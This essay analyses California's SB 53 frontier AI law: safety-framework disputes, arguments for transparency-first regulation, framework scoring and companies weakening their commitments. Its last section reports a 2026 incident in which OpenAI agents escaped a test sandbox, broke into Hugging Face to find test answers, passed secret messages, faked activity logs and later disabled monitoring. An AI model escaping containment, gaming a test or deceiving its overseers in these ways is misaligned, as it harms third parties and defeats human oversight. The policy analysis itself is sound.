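OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first release the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

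A table in the framework shows what a High rating requires. For cybersecurity, the safeguards column lists protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". (A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the company or sabotaging its research.) The risk column beside it mentions dangers that arise "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is roughly the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

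The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of using GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company said it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI argued that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

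The dispute is mostly about interpretation, because OpenAI had published many of the relevant facts. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it did not monitor internal use in real time, and that its monitoring therefore fell short of what a safeguards report on internal risks would need. If the framework required misalignment safeguards for this model, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had them. SB 53's disclosure duties worked roughly as intended here, since outsiders could compare the company's promise with its own account of what it did.

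The Midas Project's reading seems more natural because the safeguards column contains no autonomy condition. The 2025 LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had also listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability before the dispute, though with the word "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, also thought the text was clear. OpenAI's reading has some support. The column heading describes its contents as "guidelines", and a separate entry on long-range autonomy links autonomy to a misalignment report, although, as worded, that entry requires the report for any model with High capabilities.

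Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged having no robust test for this. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside firm's test of multi-stage cyberattacks. But OpenAI described "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its own tests, and US government evaluators found the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

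A court would also need a rule for resolving ambiguity. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they can read an unclear penalty law in the defendant's favor. A safety framework resembles both, and SB 53 does not specify which rule applies. Good faith might protect OpenAI from liability for its public claims of compliance, but the act has no such exception for breaking the framework itself.

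OpenAI could also dispute which document is binding. It has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of loss of control closely follows wording in SB 53. If that is the document OpenAI adopted to satisfy the act, it could claim that breaching the Preparedness Framework does not violate the law, unless one document incorporates the other. Nolan's account does not mention OpenAI making this argument.

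The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The lack of a public case would therefore not mean that the office had cleared OpenAI.

The Midas Project renewed its criticism in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that the models operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The hack makes OpenAI's February defense much harder to use for the newer models that carried it out, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had long-range autonomy in February.

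### Can a developer rewrite its way out?

Requiring a company to follow its own framework can bind it to duties that the legislature never wrote. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a higher danger level, "Critical", at which the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. SB 53 contains no such rule, but if the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's framework under the act, the Attorney General could penalize the company for breaking that promise. Supporters can therefore fairly call adherence a substantive duty, even though the company chose what it requires.

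OpenAI can still delete the promise. SB 53 requires it to publish a justification for a material change, but the justification does not have to be good, and no official has to approve the new text. Because companies have 30 days to publish a change, a company could apparently relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change several weeks later. The act does not specify whether the old or the new version would bind the company in the meantime.

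A company can rewrite its framework only within limits. A new version cannot erase a past breach, and it must still address all ten topics. The company must also explain the change publicly, so employees, journalists and legislators can object, and a misleading explanation could itself be a violation. These limits matter most for a company that is in a hurry or has overlooked one of its own commitments. A company that plans ahead can avoid most of the constraint if it accepts some embarrassment.

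In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case if OpenAI had added the autonomy condition to its framework before the release and published the change with its reasons. Instead, OpenAI explained its intended meaning in a system card note and promised to clarify the wording in future versions. By August it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new text could settle OpenAI's obligations for its next models, but it would not change what the company had promised in February.

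## The case for starting with transparency

A company can write a weak safety framework and still comply with SB 53. Many supporters of the law accept this for now, because they doubt that legislators know enough to write a better standard themselves. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers know far more than regulators about what frontier models can do and how to make them safer.
2. Models and safety methods change faster than legislatures can revise rules.
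3. A detailed rule written today may therefore lock in a bad practice, which companies would have to keep following after better ones appear.
4. If developers must disclose their methods, test results and failures, legislators will gain the evidence they need to write good rules later.
5. So the state should start by requiring disclosure and holding companies to what they disclose, and should consider stricter duties once it has the evidence.

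The claim about expertise is hard to dispute. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. But Hatheway thinks this makes independent testing more urgent, since companies that sell AI are badly placed to judge its risks. A developer may also know best how likely its model is to help a terrorist, but that expertise gives it no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) call this problem a "democratic deficit", though they agree that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones.

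The pace of change in AI is a problem for rule-writers, and it affects SB 53 too. In 2024, developers improved their models mainly by using more computing power in training. By mid-2025, much of the progress came from models that used more computing power while working on an answer, which a training threshold does not measure. Training has also become more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. After 32 months at that rate, a developer could use a quarter as many operations to match a model trained with 10^26, and so fall well below the law's threshold.

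The worry about locking in bad practice applies most strongly to detailed technical rules. If a 2025 law had required companies to run a particular set of safety tests, they might now be running tests that newer models recognize as tests. The worry applies much less to a general standard such as reasonable care, which doesn't specify a method and so can't go out of date in the same way.

### The evidence dilemma

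The first *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before they have much evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared for the danger, and perhaps unable to do anything about it.

Starting with transparency seems appealing because it imposes little burden if the risks turn out to be small, and it helps legislators learn about them if they are large. But disclosure does little to prevent harm while the evidence accumulates, so the strategy depends on having enough time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledged in June 2025 that some experts thought the most serious risks were decades away, while others thought societal-scale harm could come within months. Starting with transparency is a much better plan if the first group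 is right.

### What the California Report recommended

The academics Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group behind the report. The group took no position on any bill. It argued that policymakers can act on simulations, adversarial testing and history without waiting for people to get hurt, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do extensive damage.

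The group drew on three historical cases. One was the internet, whose designers built its early protocols for a small, trusted community. The resulting security flaws became very hard to remove. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The group concluded that the chance to build in safety early may not last. This complicates the argument for waiting, because delay can lock in bad practice just as a hasty rule can.

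Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying to spread doubt about them. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group said it was not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. It concluded that governments should use an industry's expertise but have outsiders check its claims, because "transparency alone is insufficient".

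These cases support outside checks and penalties for lying better than they support letting companies set their own standards. The group also briefly cited pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked. All three now involve standards that the state imposes, so they are odd evidence for a law that leaves the standard to the company.

Beyond disclosure, the group recommended independent evaluation of models, with legal protection for the outside researchers who do it. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting harm after release, and thresholds that governments could adapt or replace as the technology changed. Senator Scott Wiener drew on these recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final law does not require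 independent evaluation.

That leaves a gap in the "verify" part of "trust but verify". Transformer noted that without audits, catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", and quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

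### Two assessments after a year

In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment judged SB 53 "a critical first step". They wrote that several previously hypothetical risks were now documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate AI research and might then improve very quickly. They also treat some basic choices as open, including which companies the policies should cover and how detailed frameworks should be.

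The Carnegie assessment isn't fully independent of the law's design. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar worked on both. Another contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. One would expect them to view "trust but verify" favorably, though this doesn't make their judgment wrong, and they are open about what the law lacks.

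John Bailey writes from a different political direction, at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank. His *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. His colleague Bronwyn Howell puts more weight on the industries that use AI. Her *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) argues that managing risks in those industries matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that frontier developers cannot manage the risks alone.

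### Who wants transparency first

Anthropic published a transparency proposal in July 2025. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and forbid them to lie about whether they were following the framework. These requirements are close to the core of SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed two months later. The company had a commercial reason to support such a law, since it already published these documents and its competitors would have to do the same. But it knew that the law would allow weak frameworks, as its chief executive had warned in 2024.

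Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who criticized SB 1047 and now works at OpenAI, supports transparency laws mainly because he distrusts the rules the government would write instead. Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary alternative in which private bodies, overseen by the government, would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Later that year he told Transformer that SB 53 would not make the average American trust AI companies more, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

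In February 2026 Ball complained in his newsletter that the public was relying on "faith in the frontier labs". Yet in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* he opposed safety standards "at this time" because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. The Trump administration gave him an example that summer when it restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball wrote that even the officials involved didn't seem to know what a company had to do to win approval. He also criticized people in and around the administration who had treated state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic AI risk.

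Ball's example shows how badly a mandate can work when nobody has written the standard. It is less clear that the example supports waiting, because if the government is going to intervene in an emergency anyway, it would be better to have a public standard ready beforehand.

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prefers SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 because it leaves room for experimentation and bases later rules on demonstrated risks. It worries that the regular summaries of internal risk assessments could become a formality, with companies filing them even when nothing has changed. It also thinks that legislators may turn to stricter regulation if the disclosures prove useless. So even people who dislike regulation have a reason to want informative disclosures.

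### Opponents of any state rule

Some skeptics oppose even disclosure requirements. R Street Institute puts New York's RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of state policies it considers bad. When SB 53 was before the legislature, industry lobbyists complained that it would create needless paperwork and expose trade secrets. House Speaker Mike Johnson called on the leaders of frontier companies to regulate themselves, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

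Others could accept a law if Congress wrote it. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for the investment firm a16z in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue on constitutional grounds that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. On this view, California may punish a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but it has a weaker claim to tell a developer how to manage a model sold across the country. They add that inaction by Congress does not permit states to fill the gap.

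In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for a single federal law that overrides state laws, because differing rules are costly and confusing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November elections, Londono (2026) saw an opening for a light version of such a law, because any heavier bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

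The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is now somewhat weaker for frontier developers. New York's law originally differed substantially from California's, but the state amended it in March 2026 to align the two, as IAPP describes. Illinois modeled its law on California's. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three states use the same computing threshold, and OpenAI wrote one governance framework to match all three laws. The federal draft of June 2026 also closely tracked them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Differences remain, including a big one in the Illinois audit, but a company with $500 million in revenue can probably handle them.

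The argument about who should govern is harder to answer. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defended the states as "laboratories of democracy". He plans to reintroduce a bill requiring companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. But he also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and most of the risks in SB 53 would cross them. The best reply is that Congress has not acted, and in September 2026 its leaders still disagreed about whether it should regulate AI at all.

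### Evidence that companies choose

Disclosure may produce poor evidence if developers decide what to measure. The California group called current testing methods "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. Suppose one company reports that novices planned a laboratory experiment better with its model, while another reports that its model did badly on a biology quiz. A legislator could not tell from these results which model was more dangerous. A company could also skip a test it expected to go badly, and SB 53 would probably not penalize the company unless its framework had promised that test.

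Incident reports leave companies less choice, because the state defines what they must report. But a narrow or unclear definition can still leave important events unreported. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a case under the European law in which OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty was uncertain.

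Supporters can reply that imperfect disclosures are still useful. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, outsiders used OpenAI's documents to argue that it had broken a promise. Transformer points out that published policies could also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits. But these uses mostly help people judge a company's conduct, and legislators need results they can compare to learn how dangerous the models are.

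The state could ask for comparable results without deciding how safe a model must be. It might require every large developer to report the same few measurements, from a list the state updates each year. The California group wanted something like this when it said that disclosure should follow "clear standards developed by policymakers". Officials would need some technical expertise to choose the measurements, but much less than to set a limit on risk.

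### From the first step to the next

Critics also fear that disclosure will substitute for stronger rules. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute describes SB 53 as a retreat from stricter regulation and warns against letting such first steps become "a ceiling". The history of tobacco gives this fear some support, because weak federal regulation blocked stronger state efforts to protect smokers.

SB 53 does not provide for a move from transparency to stricter duties. An earlier version gave the Attorney General power to make rules, but Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final act has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature instead. Stricter duties therefore need a new bill, which companies can oppose with the arguments they used against the last one. A law could avoid this by specifying in advance the conditions under which stricter duties begin. Politics also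 helped to put transparency first. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

Still, the next step has come sooner than critics might have expected. The Illinois legislature passed a law requiring audits in May 2026, less than five months after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI endorsed it. By September, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support for independent watchdogs, and Newsom was asking for proposals that went beyond SB 53.

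This is good evidence that a transparency law need not block stricter ones, but not that legislators learn from disclosure what to write. Illinois acted too early to have learned much from California's law, and Newsom's order followed the attacks by AI agents. California also began reconsidering mandates before it had one of the law's main sources of public evidence, the Office of Emergency Services' anonymized summaries of incident reports, which don't begin until 2027.

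## Do these laws only codify what companies already did?

SB 53 made existing company practices a legal duty. One complaint is that the law demands nothing new. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies it covers were "basically already doing these things". Another complaint is that the law gives state approval to practices that aren't good enough. The first complaint matters little unless the practices are weak, because if companies were already managing catastrophic risk well, a law that made them continue would be a good law.

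Supporters agree that the law codifies existing practice, and consider this a merit. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that companies that spend money on safety are not at a disadvantage to those that break their promises. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalize what Anthropic and many competitors already did.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53 approves weak practice, asking companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that the precautions work. It points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. It also scores the law out of 5 on four of the 37 principles in a scheme for responsible AI oversight. SB 53 averages 1.75, with 2 each for governance, safety and accountability, and 1 for data stewardship.

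The score isn't very informative. Data stewardship concerns matters such as where training data comes from, which SB 53 was never meant to regulate. A more serious problem is that the critique's list of the law's main obligations omits a developer's duty to follow its own framework. That duty separates SB 53 from a nutrition label, which doesn't commit a food company to keeping calories down. But the critique is right that a developer can satisfy SB 53 without showing that its safeguards work.

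### Who had a framework before 2026

Twenty companies promised at or after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the five companies that Brookings names as covered by SB 53. So none of these five companies wrote its first framework because of SB 53.

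METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had not kept the promise, among them Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Minimax. SB 53 would require any of them to publish a framework only if it crossed the law's computing and revenue thresholds. Most of the companies without a framework may therefore fall outside the law.

Still, companies did write new documents. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with California's law when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework, which TensorFeed dates to May 2026. If that was the first version, OpenAI could hardly claim that this framework, rather than its older Preparedness Framework, was the binding document in February, when the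 Midas Project accused the company of breaking the older one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

| Developer | Framework before 2026 | What followed | Source for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023 | Separate compliance framework for SB 53, December 2025 | Bloomberg Law |
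| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Separate governance framework, reportedly May 2026 | TensorFeed |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Fuller framework by July 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Fuller framework by July 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Risk management framework | Fuller framework by July 2026 | Future of Life Institute |

The timing suggests that regulation caused some of this work. It doesn't show how much was due to California, because the same companies were preparing for the EU's rules, which also call for safety frameworks.

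Some of the information that SB 53 requires is new. No company had previously sent California regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Developers must also report certain cases in which a model deceives them, a requirement that Wiener's office called a world first. For example, a company might discover during routine testing that its model had lied about whether a safety control was working. It would have to report this if the lie materially increased catastrophic risk. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Office of Emergency Services must also give the public a way to report incidents.

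The law does add new requirements, but most of the new information goes to state officials, and outsiders can't yet tell how useful that information is. The public documents mostly extend what the leading companies already published.

### How much the frameworks promise

The most detailed evidence on framework quality comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. The researchers gave each framework between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, with lower marks for "we may" than for "we will", and combined the marks into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analyzing them,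 reducing them, and governance.

Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

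The researchers chose a deliberately ambitious benchmark and judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so these scores don't mean that the typical company manages only a fifth of its risk. A company could score well for a clear danger threshold even if it had set that threshold far too high. Scoring also involves judgment. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, used broader evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third.

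The study also covered only what the frameworks promise. That seriously limits its use for judging which company is safest, since a company with a thin framework might be careful in practice and one with an impressive framework might ignore it. The limitation matters less for judging SB 53, because the text of the framework is what the Attorney General can enforce. Judged by that text, the critics are right that the law made weak commitments binding.

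Legislators could have set a much more demanding minimum using only promises that companies had already made. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. However, companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and it may be easy for a company to promise elaborate safeguards for dangerous models if it isn't building any.

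The gap also varies by subject. The best governance commitments combined would score 75 percent, against a median of 20, and many of them resemble long-established practice in banking and aviation. The best commitments on analyzing risk would together score only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods. This weakens the argument for starting with transparency in governance but supports it in risk analysis. Legislators could have required internal audits or a risk committee on the board without waiting for better science, but they had more reason to hesitate before setting a limit on how much risk a model may pose.

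SaferAI scored documents from before the law took effect. In a more recent index, the Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

### Can the law stop a company from lowering its bar?

Companies were already weakening their frameworks in 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. xAI's February draft committed it to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, xAI had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a doubling of the earlier rate of progress as an example, which the company replaced with vaguer wording. It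 also allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk the model added compared with competitors' models. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their reasons for material changes like these. Supporters say this prevents silent backsliding. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

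About two months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known commitment in the industry. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023 as the first frontier safety framework, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, explains that version 3.0 removed the pledge. The new version also turned some expensive future safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place.

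The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no single developer could provide some of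 the safeguards it had envisaged. A RAND report had called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic also thought that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish an overall assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honor. The policy director of METR, which tests AI models, was more worried. Zhang and colleagues report that he feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually with no clear point at which anyone has to stop.

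SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from changing its RSP, because the company had already separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December, it said that this would be its framework under the law and that the RSP would remain voluntary. Its summary of the compliance framework mentions no pledge to pause, so the Attorney General would probably have had no case. Even if the RSP had been the legally binding framework, Anthropic would only have had to publish its reasons for the change, which it did anyway, at length.

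SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from lowering its standards, and it requires a company to explain changes only to the document the company has designated. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's RSP rather than its compliance framework because they considered the RSP more comprehensive, which suggests that Anthropic had put some of its promises in a document the state could not enforce.

However, SB 53 seems to have preserved some commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its categories and removed its references to cyber operations. The company's compliance framework, as Anthropic described it in December, covers all of these. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes them, so Anthropic would find it hard to remove them from that framework.

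Under some frameworks, safety standards can also fall without any change to the text. Google DeepMind and Meta both judge some dangers partly by what other models can already do. If one company releases a risky model without safeguards, its competitors can do the same and still follow their own frameworks, so an adherence law does not stop them.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge are also a good argument for prescriptive mandates. If adopting a safeguard alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, a law that imposes it on every competitor removes that disadvantage. Williams and Freund similarly write that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But a mandate would not help with safeguards that nobody knows how to build, and a California law might not bind every competitor.

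### What legal force adds

Supporters of codification also say that it binds laggards. Among the largest developers, these are mostly companies that published a framework and then neglected it. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Nobody could fine xAI for that, but a large developer that released a new frontier model without a transparency report today could owe a penalty. The fuller frameworks of 2026 are some evidence that legal deadlines get such companies to act, though much of the improvement may be due to Europe's rules.

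The ban on false statements is a clearer gain. It applies to anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. Anthropic may be free to abandon its safety goals, but if it knowingly misreported its tests in a published risk assessment, the Attorney General could sue. The ban also makes it less useful for a company to keep its most impressive promises in an unenforceable document, because the company can't legally lie about whether it is keeping them. It is harder to say how much the ban deters companies, because outsiders can't easily detect a lie about internal tests.

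That makes employees important, and SB 53 protects them well beyond what most companies had promised. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and G42 at 90 percent for protecting staff who speak up, and Microsoft and xAI at 75 percent. Most of the others scored 10 percent or less. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but included no promise against retaliation. SB 53 now gives covered employees at all the large developers a legal right against retaliation, regardless of their employer's framework.

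That right covers only safety staff, so an engineer on another team who noticed a broken promise would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. But that law is more useful than it was before 2026, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law.

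## The 2026 AI agent hacks as a test of SB 53

In July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI lost control of some of its own models on a large scale while testing how well they could hack. To get an accurate result, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. The models got out without being told to, guessed that another AI company, Hugging Face, might be storing the answers to the test, and broke into its systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

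About 700 AI agents, working without human supervision, joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General filed against OpenAI in November. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

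The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly, but doesn't give the public total. The count of more than 80 is hard to interpret because a brief escape within OpenAI's own network and a break-in at another company might both count as losing control.

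### Why the state did not expect a report

Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His office receives the incident reports. The table compares what happened with each part of the definition, taken from AGORA's copy of the statute.

| Type of critical safety incident | The July hack | Does it fit? |
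|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported theft of weights and no reported injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | An unsupervised cyberattack by models that had escaped OpenAI's control, but no sign of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage | Almost certainly not |
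| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked activity logs during a test of their hacking ability | Arguable |

The injury requirement was the main reason the loss-of-control category did not apply. If the agents had destroyed $500 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the category still would not have applied, and the damage would have been too small to count as catastrophic.

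Legislators introduced this limit late. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the provision on hacking incidents at the last minute. SB 53's whistleblower section appears to retain some of the earlier, broader wording, since it counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if the theft damages property.

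The deception category is harder to dismiss. SB 53 excludes evaluations from this category alone, and only if the developer designed them to elicit the deceptive behavior. That is narrower than KQED's account, which said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to test hacking, not to elicit the fake logs that agents used to hide from OpenAI.

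OpenAI would still have had to report the deception only if it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it did, since hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight and some had covered their tracks. The office could reply that the attack was not close to killing 50 people, and that it revealed an existing risk rather than increasing it. The act does not specify what the increase should be measured against.

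Snow also spoke before two AI research groups that OpenAI had let investigate, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings in late August. The office did not seem to change its view afterwards. Its spokesperson told Mission Local for a 9 September article that SB 53 was never intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

A later discovery may fit the deception category better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did so deceptively and during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records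 law.

### Why the European rules reached further

The hack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis by Bastians and Herbosch. OpenAI disclosed the hack to the European AI Office. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

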